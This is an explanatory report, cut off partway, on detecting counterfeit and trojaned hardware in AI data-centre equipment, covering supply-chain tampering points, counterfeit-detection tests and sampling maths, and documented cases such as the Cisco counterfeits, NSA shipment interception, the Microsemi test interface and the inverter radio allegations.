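# Detecting counterfeit and trojaned hardware in AI computing infrastructure

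## How an AI server is built and where it can be tampered with

Hardware assurance means checking whether a chip, circuit board or whole computer is what its seller claims, and whether anyone has secretly changed it between design and installation. It is needed because chips are often designed by one company and made by another. Most companies that design chips no longer own a modern factory, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, and have to trust what comes back. Their customers have to trust the designer, the foundry and everyone who handles the product afterwards.

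AI companies train and run their models on accelerators such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists corrupting models and extracting information among the things a malicious circuit in such a chip could do. Governments also have an interest, because rules about who may own accelerators, and possible agreements about their use, are based on the assumption that the hardware is what it appears to be.

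### The parts and their firmware

NVIDIA, the leading seller of accelerators, now offers them by the rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and pass work to the accelerators. NVIDIA reports that such racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other operators. Each accelerator shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which keep the numbers that make up a model close to the circuits that multiply them. Network cards link the server to other servers. Some of these cards, which NVIDIA sells as DPUs, have their own processors and take over networking and security tasks. Switches direct traffic within and between racks. A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on the server's board that lets staff manage the server remotely, even when it is off.

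Almost all of these parts carry firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about two dozen items with their own version numbers in a single server. They include the BMC, the BIOS that starts the main board and its CPUs, the GPUs, the switch chips between the GPUs, network cards, solid-state drives, power supplies, and small chips that only repeat electrical signals. High-bandwidth memory is not listed. Some of the listed parts come from eight companies other than NVIDIA, including Broadcom, Intel, Samsung and Micron. The guide covers drives and power supplies from more than one maker, so two genuine servers of the same model may well contain different parts.

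A rack adds more firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* has separate files for two kinds of network card, the switches and the power shelves. The NVLink switch, which connects accelerators, is itself a computer with a BMC, a BIOS and a root of trust, the small part of a device that checks everything else and that the owner trusts without checking. NVIDIA lists the switch's BMC firmware file at about 65 megabytes and its root of trust file at about 225 kilobytes. Nearly all the code, and so nearly all the room for mistakes or for hiding something, is outside the root of trust.

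### From design to resale

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, traces a chip's path through the supply chain and examines who holds the design at each stage, in what form, and who could change it. An NVIDIA accelerator follows much the same path.

Engineers first describe a chip's circuit as text in a hardware description language, somewhat as a programmer writes code. Chip companies commonly buy some blocks of the design from other firms. (NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the company licenses technology from third parties, though not which technology.) Design software turns the text into a netlist, which lists the chip's standard cells and the wires between them. Each standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one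 logic function. More software turns the netlist into a layout, the file that sets where everything goes on the chip. Some companies give this work to an external design house, which usually also adds test circuits that let engineers read the chip's internal state. An employee, the supplier of a bought-in block or the supplier of the design software could secretly change the design at this stage. The eventual buyer doesn't see the design, since NVIDIA protects its designs partly as trade secrets.

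The layout then goes to a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung for NVIDIA's chips. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, the chip will match its design only if the layout file is sent securely, nobody tampers with the wafers or the masks that carry the pattern, and the factory follows the specified process exactly. Someone inside the foundry, or on the way to it, could interfere with any of these. Once the chip is made, the buyer can examine it, and in principle it contains all the evidence of tampering. Finding that evidence requires milling or etching away the chip's material and imaging it under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

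The next step is packaging. NVIDIA uses a technique called CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a common base. NVIDIA buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The circuits are already in silicon by this stage, so Sisejkovic and colleagues rule out changes to the design, but whoever packages the chip could still add a component or tamper with the pins. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, report that some security analyses of GPUs treat memory inside the package as trustworthy because an attacker can't tap the connection between it and the processor. That reasoning doesn't rule out tampering by the firm that made the memory or did the packaging, since it only covers attackers who arrive after packaging.

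Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products, and NVIDIA's subcontractors also help procure components. NVIDIA warns investors that its suppliers, or their suppliers, may change products without its testing and approval. Such changes would be hard to police in a supply chain this large. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* gives 1.2 million parts for a GB200 NVL72, a rack of the previous generation, and NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries behind Vera Rubin. During assembly or testing, someone could fit a different component or load altered firmware. A buyer can at least open the case, inspect the boards and read serial numbers and firmware versions, although the versions are only what the device itself reports.

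While the equipment is in transit, a distributor or carrier can't redesign a chip but can swap one device for another. Dell tests its racks in the factory and again at the customer's site, and NVIDIA reports that it can turn a rack over in 24 hours. Such tests establish that the machine works, but a machine with a well-hidden change can also pass them. Once the machine is in the data centre, the operator's staff can physically access it and install firmware, while a customer who rents it over the internet never sees the hardware. Some equipment is later resold. NVIDIA acknowledges that its products, new or previously sold, may turn up on an unauthorised "gray market", where a buyer can inspect the part but often has little evidence of its history beyond what the seller says.

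Sisejkovic and colleagues score these threats by the effort an attack takes and the impact it can have. Effort depends on how much an attacker must work out about the design before making a targeted change, and ranges from 1 for source code to 5 for a finished device. They halve this score if the attacker works outside the design owner's premises. Impact ranges from 1 to 4 and is highest when an outsider has direct access to the design. An external design house with the source code scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, a foundry altering the layout scores 1.5 and 4, and an equipment maker swapping finished devices scores 2.5 and 2. The researchers conclude that design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat.

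They chose these values by judgement, so the ranking largely reflects their existing view that outsiders who have the design are dangerous. They also suspect that several people working together along the chain may be more likely than a lone attacker, which a stage-by-stage score can't capture. More importantly, they assume throughout that the company that owns the design is honest. That assumption suits a chip designer worried about its foundry, but a government that buys accelerators from abroad may be worried about the designer itself.

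### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not. *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), a clause in US defence contracts, applies the term to unauthorised copies, used parts sold as new, and parts with false serial numbers, date codes or performance characteristics. An accelerator sold as new after three years in a data centre is counterfeit by this definition, even if the foundry made it exactly as designed.

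A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit that makes it do something its designer did not intend. It typically has a trigger, the event that sets it off, and a payload, the harm it does. For example, a circuit might stay idle until a rare value appears and then corrupt the chip's results. Lee and colleagues note that a trojan can pass manufacturers' tests of finished chips because its trigger is rare. A secret function added by the designing company itself is usually called a backdoor, but it poses the same problem for a buyer. In 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan outside research, and wondered whether a company that found one would announce it.

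Firmware compromise means someone unauthorised has replaced or altered a device's firmware. For example, an intruder can gain lasting access to a server by installing modified BMC firmware, without changing the BMC chip itself.

A plain vulnerability is a weakness that nobody planted. Rowhammer, which Lee and colleagues describe, is a well-known example. Repeatedly accessing some rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows because the cells interfere with one another. Accidental flaws in BMC firmware are also plain vulnerabilities, until somebody uses one to install their own firmware.

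A trojan, a firmware compromise and a vulnerability can all produce the same visible symptoms, such as leaked data or wrong results. One problem can also bring another, since an attacker may use a vulnerability to alter firmware, and a counterfeit network card may arrive with altered firmware. A trojan differs from a design error only in intent, which inspecting the chip cannot reveal. Marketing also blurs these distinctions. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA advertises "hardware-level attestation to ensure the system is tamper-proof". Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it is running. It can expose the wrong firmware, but it does not check the circuit for additions.

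The confusion matters in practice because the remedies differ. A defence contractor quarantines a counterfeit and reports it. An operator can often replace tampered firmware with a clean copy, and a manufacturer can patch or work around many vulnerabilities. A trojan in silicon stays until someone removes the chip.

### Four questions to ask of a device

Each of these questions calls for its own kind of evidence.

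| Question | What a "no" would mean | Checks that can help answer it | What those checks leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the part it claims to be? | A counterfeit | Purchase records, physical inspection, electrical tests, a cryptographic identity in the chip | Whether a genuine part contains a trojan |
| Was it made as designed? | A manufacturing fault, or a trojan from the foundry or packaging plant | Images of the chip set against its layout; measurements of side channels, physical traces of activity such as power use | Whether the layout already contained the trojan |
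| Is the design itself honest? | A trojan from an employee, a block supplier or design software, or the designer's own backdoor | Review and mathematical analysis of the source text and netlist | What the foundry did afterwards |
| Is it running the intended firmware? | A firmware compromise, or an outdated version | Secure boot, in which a device runs only firmware with an approved digital signature; attestation | Whether the circuits are sound, and whether the intended firmware has flaws |

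The table has no row for plain vulnerabilities, because a device can pass on all four counts and still have one. The answers also depend on each other. The suspect device produces its own attestation, so trusting its firmware report means assuming that nobody has tampered with the circuits that produce and sign it.

### The golden reference

To find out whether a foundry made a chip as designed, an inspector has to compare it with a golden reference, which is a design file, chip or measurement known to be good. The inspector can compare pictures of the chip with the intended shapes in the layout file, or compare its power use or signal delays with those of a golden chip.

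Most buyers of AI chips have neither the layout nor a golden chip. The designer keeps the layout, so a buyer needs the designer's cooperation or has to take its word that somebody made the comparison. *LASCA* (2020) gives two reasons why a golden chip is extremely difficult or even impossible to get. Often only one or a very few foundries can make an advanced chip, and the buyer may trust none of them. Where a trusted foundry does exist, making a small batch just for comparison usually costs too much. Another chip from the same production line doesn't help if the buyer doubts the line itself, which is the situation *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) starts from.

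Cutting up a few chips doesn't show that the rest are sound, because a foundry could tamper with only part of a batch, a risk also described in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*. If one chip in a hundred were altered, an inspector who destroyed ten at random would miss the tampering about nine times in ten.

*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) cautions that even with a true golden chip, a direct comparison of side channels can be inaccurate, because no two chips come off a production line exactly alike. A trojan may also change only a few registers, while NVIDIA's Blackwell platform has 208 billion transistors across its two GPU dies, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's Exaflop supercomputer-in-a-rack looks like* (2024). Researchers have therefore proposed methods that do not need a golden chip,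 such as comparing parts of one chip with each other or with predicted measurements.

Firmware is easier to check. NVIDIA publishes version numbers and supplies the packages to its customers, so an operator can compare them with what is running on a machine. Because the reference comes from NVIDIA, this comparison can expose a change made by an intruder but not one made by NVIDIA itself.

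## Counterfeit parts and the tests that catch them

Checking whether a part is what its seller says it is is usually easier than ruling out a trojan. The buyer doesn't need the chip's layout, and a genuine part from an authorised dealer can often serve as the golden reference, because most counterfeiters falsify a part's label, age or source without altering its circuit. The electronics trade has standards, test laboratories and two decades of statistics for this work, but they barely cover accelerators.

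### Six kinds of counterfeit

Counterfeiters take recycled parts from discarded equipment, clean them and sell them as new. A recycled chip may work perfectly on arrival, but earlier use has shortened its remaining life, and the heat used to remove it from the old board may have damaged it. Accelerators in a large training run work in sync, so one that fails early can delay many others.

Relabelled parts carry a false model number, speed grade or date. A memory chip labelled as a faster model may crash at the advertised speed or not work in the machine at all.

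Overproduced parts are units that a factory makes beyond its customer's order and sells without permission. They can be identical to genuine parts, though the factory may not have run the final tests on them. An operator who buys them may lose only the warranty. They are a bigger problem for a government that estimates the number of accelerators from the designer's sales records, because those records don't include them.

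A clone is a copy made without the design owner's permission. It may carry firmware of unknown origin and may stop working after an official update.

Out-of-specification parts include those that failed the manufacturer's tests but were sold as good. These are arguably the worst kind for AI work, because a chip that occasionally miscalculates without crashing can spoil results long before anyone suspects the hardware.

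Any of these can come with forged papers, such as a false certificate or test report, and so can a sound part with an unknown history. If a manufacturer later recalls a batch, the operator can't tell which machines contain parts from it.

Replica servers that someone shows to export inspectors are fakes too, but they belong with the export controls they are meant to defeat.

### From the paperwork to the test bench

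The main standards come from SAE International, an engineering body. AS5553 covers how a company should choose suppliers, check deliveries, quarantine suspect parts and report them. The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) covers laboratory testing. Its requirements apply once a buyer has decided to use parts that came from a broker or have no documented history back to the manufacturer, so a company that buys only from authorised sellers may never need it.

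The cheapest check is to ask the seller for documents tracing the part back to its original manufacturer, then ask the manufacturer whether the serial numbers, dates and quantities make sense. Akhoundov mentions in *2025 Annual Report* that the connector maker Omnetics found distributors in China offering more of its product than it had ever made. In an older test, reported in *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the US Congress's audit office, GAO, obtained 16 supposedly military-grade parts through internet purchasing platforms. None was legitimate, and some had part numbers that match no authentic part. Bad paperwork is stronger evidence that a part is counterfeit than good paperwork is that it's authentic, because a genuine certificate can accompany a swapped part.

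Inspectors next examine the part under magnification, ideally beside a genuine example, looking for crooked printing, scratches and old solder. Counterfeiters often sand off the original marking, hide the damage under a black coating and print a new marking, so laboratories wipe the surface with acetone or a stronger solvent to see whether the coating comes off. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts, warns of a clear coat that resists solvents but may flake when scraped. Visual inspection does no harm, but wiping and scraping can ruin a sample's finish. These tests miss overproduced chips and can miss well-cleaned recycled chips that still have their true markings. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) concentrates on microcircuits, multi-chip modules and components with metal legs, and leaves users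 to develop extra criteria for anything else.

X-ray imaging shows the inside of a sealed package without destroying it, including the size and position of the silicon die and its connections. It is fast enough to cover many devices. It reveals a missing or wrong-sized die, and it can also show damage from prising or unsoldering a part from its old board, according to SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods*. But it usually can't distinguish a reject from a good chip made on the same production line.

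Laboratories use X-ray fluorescence to analyze the materials in a part. A beam makes the part's atoms emit X-rays at energies that differ by element. The test leaves the part intact and can detect, for example, lead in contacts that should have none. It mostly measures the surface, and it reveals little when the counterfeit was made from a genuine product of the company whose part it imitates.

A laboratory can get more conclusive results by opening a sample. It removes the lid or dissolves the package, reads the maker's marks on the die and compares the die with a genuine one. This exposes most relabelled chips and many clones. It also destroys the part, so the chips installed in a server have never been examined this way.

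Electrical testing compares a part's behaviour with its data sheet. RF Essentials, an online engineering glossary, places it before opening samples. SAE International bases the choice of tests on the type of part and the level of risk. Electrical tests range from a quick check of the connections to a full set of measurements at high and low temperatures. Thorough electrical testing is the best way to find rejects, but it is poor at detecting most other fakes. Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits ERAI logged in 2025 had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed. If the rest had no recorded result, two-thirds of the parts with a result had passed.

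That ratio is rough. Akhoundov thinks the real pass rate is higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. But the figures also omit some fakes that failed, because ERAI classes a part that has failed only an electrical test as "nonconforming", not as a suspect counterfeit. Whatever the true rate, a fake that works will pass the trial run that a data centre gives a new server, because that run is mainly an electrical test.

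| Kind of counterfeit | Check most likely to catch it | How it can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Visual inspection and X-ray, for signs of earlier use | Careful cleaning, with no damage from removal |
| Relabelled | Solvent test; opening a sample | The seller mixes genuine parts into the lot, and the laboratory tests those |
| Overproduced | The manufacturer's records of serial numbers and quantities | The part is physically identical to a genuine one |
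| Cloned | Opening a sample and comparing it with a genuine part | The buyer has no genuine part of the same version |
| Out of specification | A long electrical test across the full range of conditions | The fault is rare, or the test is short |
| Sold with forged papers | Asking whoever supposedly issued them | The seller has copied a real certificate |

A cryptographic identity inside a chip could help with several of these, particularly clones, and the section on attestation explains how it works.

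### What the statistics count

ERAI logged 748 suspect or substandard parts in 2025, down 29.1% from the 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. Most of that drop is due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024. Without that batch, the drop is about 7%. The 2025 total is close to ERAI's totals for 2022 (768) and 2023 (786). About 69% of the 2025 parts were suspect counterfeits. The others had failed some requirement but showed no clear signs of fraud.

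Worldwide chip sales rose by more than 25% in the same year, so one might have expected more reports. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. That may well be true of accelerators, but it can't be the full explanation, since the other 65% of the growth brought no rise in reports either.

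ERAI's list of brands first reported in 2025 includes Supermicro, which builds AI servers, and Barefoot Networks, which designed chips for network switches, but it doesn't specify the products. Among all reported parts, programmable logic chips were the most common type, and Xilinx, which makes them, was the most common brand. Buying only current products doesn't eliminate the risk, since 36% of the reported parts were still in production, compared with 60% that were obsolete.

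The other main source is the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which US agencies and contractors warn each other about bad parts. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 suspect counterfeit reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. That figure is now a decade old, and it is better evidence of how agencies and contractors report counterfeits than of how common counterfeits are. Defense News (2016), citing the same audit, said that the US Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency had reported no cases, while three companies had filed 103 of the 526 reports. According to ERAI (2013), an earlier Senate inquiry found about 1,800 suspect cases in the defence supply chain in 2009 and 2010 but only 271 GIDEP reports.

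GAO found that nobody was checking whether agencies reported as required. The Defense Logistics Agency required much stronger evidence than the Navy did before filing a report, and agencies often withheld their reports from industry. The Defense Department issued new instructions on all three points in 2022. A 2019 federal rule also requires contractors to screen GIDEP reports, according to slides from a conference of the defence industry association NDIA.

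Reporting rules don't remove the usual reasons companies have for keeping quiet. A company that reports a counterfeit reveals that it bought one, may fear a lawsuit from the seller, and can often ask for a refund instead. Undetected counterfeits never reach a database. In ERAI's 2025 figures, independent distributors supplied 48% of the reports, test laboratories 32%, contract manufacturers 14%, and makers of components and equipment about 5%. That leaves almost none from anyone else, including companies that run data centres. The low number of reports about AI hardware is therefore weak evidence that counterfeits are rare there.

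### Fake graphics cards and the memory shortage

The recent GPU cases concern consumer cards. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, describes an NVIDIA gaming card with a piece of plastic for a processor, production dates in 2030 and no working memory. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that the victim was a well-known hardware dealer. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a later case, in which the buyer of a broken card got a more realistic dummy processor and swapped memory chips. Tom's Hardware also reports, in *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands*, that a seller in Germany took about $5,000 from two people for stripped-out RTX 5090s.

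These are crude frauds, and switching the card on would expose most of them. They work on buyers who can't test before paying, or who expect a broken card anyway. A data centre that tests its deliveries would notice at once, so these cases are weak evidence about subtler problems such as worn accelerators in new boxes. But counterfeiters do target server parts. ServeTheHome, which covers server hardware, has reported on fake Intel Xeon E5 processors and fake Intel i350 network adapters.

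Memory is more worrying because it is in short supply. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, with supply unlikely to meet demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Shortages push buyers towards unfamiliar online sellers, and Smith's *2024 Numbers Crunch* links this pattern to the risk of bad parts. By September 2026, some smaller phone and laptop makers had to test incoming memory chips for fakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

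CNews' *Онлайн-магазины наводнила поддельная память DDR5 знаменитых брендов* (2026) reports that the memory brands G.Skill and V-Color found large numbers of near-perfect imitations of their DDR5 modules on Chinese marketplaces. DDR5 is the current generation of main memory. Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026), which relies on one person's post, describes a supposed Kingston DDR5 module containing older DDR4 chips with new labels. The buyer found the chips and traces of soldering after removing the metal cover.

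TweakPC's *Speicherkrise zwingt Smartphone-Hersteller zu gebrauchten RAM-Chips* (2026) reports that several phone makers are considering using reconditioned memory chips. A used chip sold as used isn't counterfeit, but a larger trade in salvaged chips would give counterfeiters more stock to relabel.

The shortage is probably increasing counterfeiting, but the evidence so far is anecdotal, and ERAI's latest annual count ends before any of the reported cases. The risk to AI companies varies by component. High-bandwidth memory is hard for a reseller to swap because it sits inside the accelerator's package. Ordinary memory modules and drives are easy to swap, so an operator looking for spares on the open market faces much the same risk as the phone makers.

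### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

In the best-documented large case, Florida resident Onur Aksoy ran at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts that imported tens of thousands of networking devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them as new Cisco products. Most were older, cheaper models, some of them discarded, that counterfeiters had altered to look like better ones, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*, 2024). The counterfeiters often added pirated software and components to get around Cisco's authenticity checks, then packed the devices in fake boxes with fake documents.

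The business took in more than $100 million. Prosecutors put the retail value of the goods at hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the $1 billion in the indictment (Department of Justice, 2022). Buyers included hospitals, schools and government agencies. Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in systems supporting US fighter jets, attack helicopters and bombers. In May 2024 a judge sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison, and Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution. The plea deal also allowed the destruction of the seized goods (Department of Justice, *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking*, 2024).

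US customs seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy responded to some of the seizures and letters with false customs paperwork and forged documents, and often went back to the same supplier after a seizure. So customs can catch a counterfeiter repeatedly without alerting the eventual buyers. Prosecutors described equipment that failed or malfunctioned, sometimes costing a customer tens of thousands of dollars, but they did not accuse Aksoy of spying.

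In *The Fake Cisco*, Janushkevich (2020) investigated for the security company F-Secure whether two counterfeit Cisco switches contained a backdoor. An IT company had bought the switches unknowingly and found out they were counterfeit when they stopped working after a software upgrade. Compared with a genuine switch, they had misaligned printing, port numbers in the wrong shade and no holographic sticker. Solder residue inside one suggested that someone had replaced a memory chip. In the other, someone had erased the markings on two components with a laser.

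Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a backdoor. The software changes served only to get past Cisco's authenticity checks. To make them, the counterfeiters bypassed the switches' secure boot using a flaw that was not publicly known at the time and that also affected the genuine switch. Their motive was probably profit, but they still weakened the customer's security, and an intruder who had already broken in could have found it easier to keep access.

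Two switches from one victim are too few to show what other counterfeits contain. The negative finding is also firmer for software than for hardware, because Janushkevich couldn't fully identify the components with erased markings. The main software file stored on one counterfeit was identical to Cisco's own, so a simple file comparison would have missed it. Even this incomplete analysis took specialists considerable work, which no operator could repeat for every switch it owns.

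### How many parts to check

Most buyers therefore test a sample. Suppose a share *p* of a large lot is fake. A part picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such parts are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of parts are fake, checking 100 parts will find at least one fake about 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 checks. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of parts that are fake, so if one part in a thousand is fake, it takes nearly 3,000. A buyer who checks 299 parts and finds no fakes can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are fake, but not that none are. Hardly any buyers will check 299 accelerators with a test that destroys them.

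The formula also assumes that the test detects every fake. If it detects only one in three, *p* becomes *p*/3. The chance of finding at least one fake in 100 checks then falls to about 28%, and reaching 95% takes about 900 checks.

Random selection is hard to achieve. A seller who chooses the samples, or knows which box the inspector will open, can make sure those parts are genuine. Fakes also tend to come from one supplier or in one carton. If a lot has ten cartons of 100 parts and one carton is entirely fake, 100 checks spread at random over the whole lot will almost certainly find a fake, but checking every part in one randomly chosen carton will find one only 10% of the time. The buyer should draw up the list of serial numbers to test, include parts from every carton and supplier, and keep the list from the seller until delivery.

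## Publicly known cases and claims of hardware tampering

The counterfeiters in the Cisco cases altered hardware to make money. There is much less public evidence of anyone altering it to spy or sabotage. That evidence consists of one well-documented programme, some laboratory work, and several accusations that the accused deny. It is strongest for US intelligence's interception of network equipment and weakest for the accusation against NVIDIA's H20 accelerator.

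### Documented: equipment intercepted in transit

According to *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, an internal article written in June 2010 by a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to its targets and took them to a secret location. Staff there installed "beacon implants", which contact the NSA from inside the target's network, then repacked the devices and sent them on. One beacon called back after several months, and the NSA used it to break further into the device and survey the network around it. The manager rated such operations among the most productive of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit.

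The public learned of this in May 2014 from *No Place to Hide*, a book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald. According to Maass in *Core Secrets*, the book included a photograph of agents opening intercepted packages. Maass also cites other NSA documents suggesting that clandestine agents in the field may do some of this work. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015) notes in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that one of the opened boxes was Cisco's and that *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version of the document in January 2015.

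Cisco responded to the report in *Customer Recommendations* (2014), denying that it worked with any government to weaken its products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and by March 2015 the company was shipping equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder.

The evidence is strong because it is the agency's own account. A manager writing for colleagues might exaggerate a programme's success but is unlikely to have invented the programme. The article doesn't give the number or models of the devices, or specify whether the implants were extra components or altered firmware. In either case, the NSA tampered with finished equipment rather than building a trojan into a chip at the factory, so even an honest manufacturer with a well-run factory couldn't have prevented it. The device that called back had evidently passed any checks its buyer made before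 connecting it.

### Demonstrated in a laboratory: the Microsemi access feature

Most laboratory demonstrations use trojans that researchers built themselves, often to test detection methods. (The section on comparing chips with their designs covers how many of these trojans inspectors find.) A 2012 dispute concerned a chip already on sale, the ProASIC3. It was sold by the US company Microsemi, which had acquired Actel, the chip's original maker. The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. Its users included makers of military equipment.

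In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) describe using side-channel measurements to extract a secret key that gave undocumented access to a Microsemi chip. Someone with the key could switch off the chip's security, read or replace the customer's design, or permanently damage the device. The same key worked in every chip of four product families. Microsemi couldn't remove the feature from chips already sold because it was part of the silicon. Skorobogatov and Woods believed this was the first documented discovery of a backdoor in a real-world chip.

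Microsemi replied that the feature was an internal test facility, which factories use to check new chips and investigate failed ones. The company said it had disabled the feature in all shipped devices, that only a customer's own passcode could reopen it, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked it altogether. The researchers answered that customers had never learned of an extra step needed to protect the feature, and that an attacker could defeat even the strongest setting. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces both replies. SecurityWeek asked whether the researchers had tested a new chip or a used one, which might explain how they could reach a feature that Microsemi had supposedly disabled.

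Skorobogatov reports in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface. The two sides still disagreed about what to call it and how dangerous it was.

News stories had meanwhile presented the finding as evidence of a Chinese plot. Skorobogatov points out that the papers never blamed China, but an earlier letter from the researchers to government officials had described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", which helps explain the misunderstanding. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the discovery, since they were seeking funding for their scanning technology and a company held a patent on it. That is a reason to be cautious about the word "backdoor", but Microsemi confirmed that the feature exists.

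A researcher quoted by Schneier thought Actel had probably bought the test circuit as a ready-made block and saw it as a debugging aid. A foundry would find it very hard to add such a complex function, but could more easily switch on one that the designer had meant to leave off, which would create a small trojan based on an innocent feature.

A debugging feature and a backdoor can be hard to tell apart because both give privileged access to someone who knows a secret. Comparing the chip with its layout doesn't help if the designer put the feature in the layout. The best evidence of the designer's intent would be internal design records, which outsiders seldom see. An attacker who obtains the secret can use the access regardless of why it exists.

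### Alleged, then partly checked: radios in power inverters

A similar confusion may explain a more recent scare about inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that grids and buildings use. Data centres use inverters in backup power systems and in any on-site solar or battery plant. Someone who could switch them off remotely might interrupt the power to thousands of accelerators without touching a server.

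In May 2025, Reuters (via TechCentral) cited two unnamed people who said US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two sources said batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the firewall between a power company's equipment and the internet. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined.

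China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called "distorting and smearing" of the country's infrastructure achievements. The US Department of Energy said that manufacturers often failed to document their products' functions and that undocumented functions might not be malicious. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

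Two further reports added little to the story, though they seemed to support it. A Danish trade group announced that unexplained components had been found in imported energy equipment, but in June it ruled out a link to the US reports. In August the US highway agency told road authorities to scan their solar-powered equipment for hidden radios. Reuters' *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) quotes the transport department as saying the warning "summarises public and unclassified reporting", so the warning may partly repeat the original news story and isn't independent confirmation.

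The Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Its report, dated January 2026, went to energy companies but not to the public. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) says the laboratories found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions. Two inverters communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. It added that documentation often lists only the communication features the manufacturer has activated, so an inverter that hasn't been tampered with may still contain a radio its owner doesn't know about.

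That is the best public evidence, and it weakens the original allegation without disproving it. If 1% of inverters had a malicious radio, inspecting 30 at random would have only about a 26% chance of finding at least one. The published accounts omit how the laboratories chose the 30. The conclusion also covers inverters, whereas the clearest claim about cellular radios concerned batteries. According to Groom, who reported on the analysis for Reuters, the department also warned that any inverter that can communicate carries some risk of remote access.

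In July 2026 the US communications regulator added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, which bars new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale (FCC, 2026). The government cited the lack of a secure domestic supply chain and the danger that foreign firms could use inverters' remote connections to switch them off or collect data. Both reasons apply even to inverters whose radios are fully documented. In August the regulator narrowed the listing to inverters that interact with the grid and have, or can accept, a communications component, as Troutman's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains. Backup equipment that never feeds power to the grid may therefore fall outside the listing.

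### Disputed: the Supermicro boards

The best-known allegation of hardware tampering involves the server maker Supermicro. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had secretly fitted spy chips to Supermicro's server motherboards and had infiltrated Apple, Amazon and other US companies this way. Amazon supposedly discovered the tampering in 2015, when it found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that wasn't part of the board's design, according to a summary in EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018).

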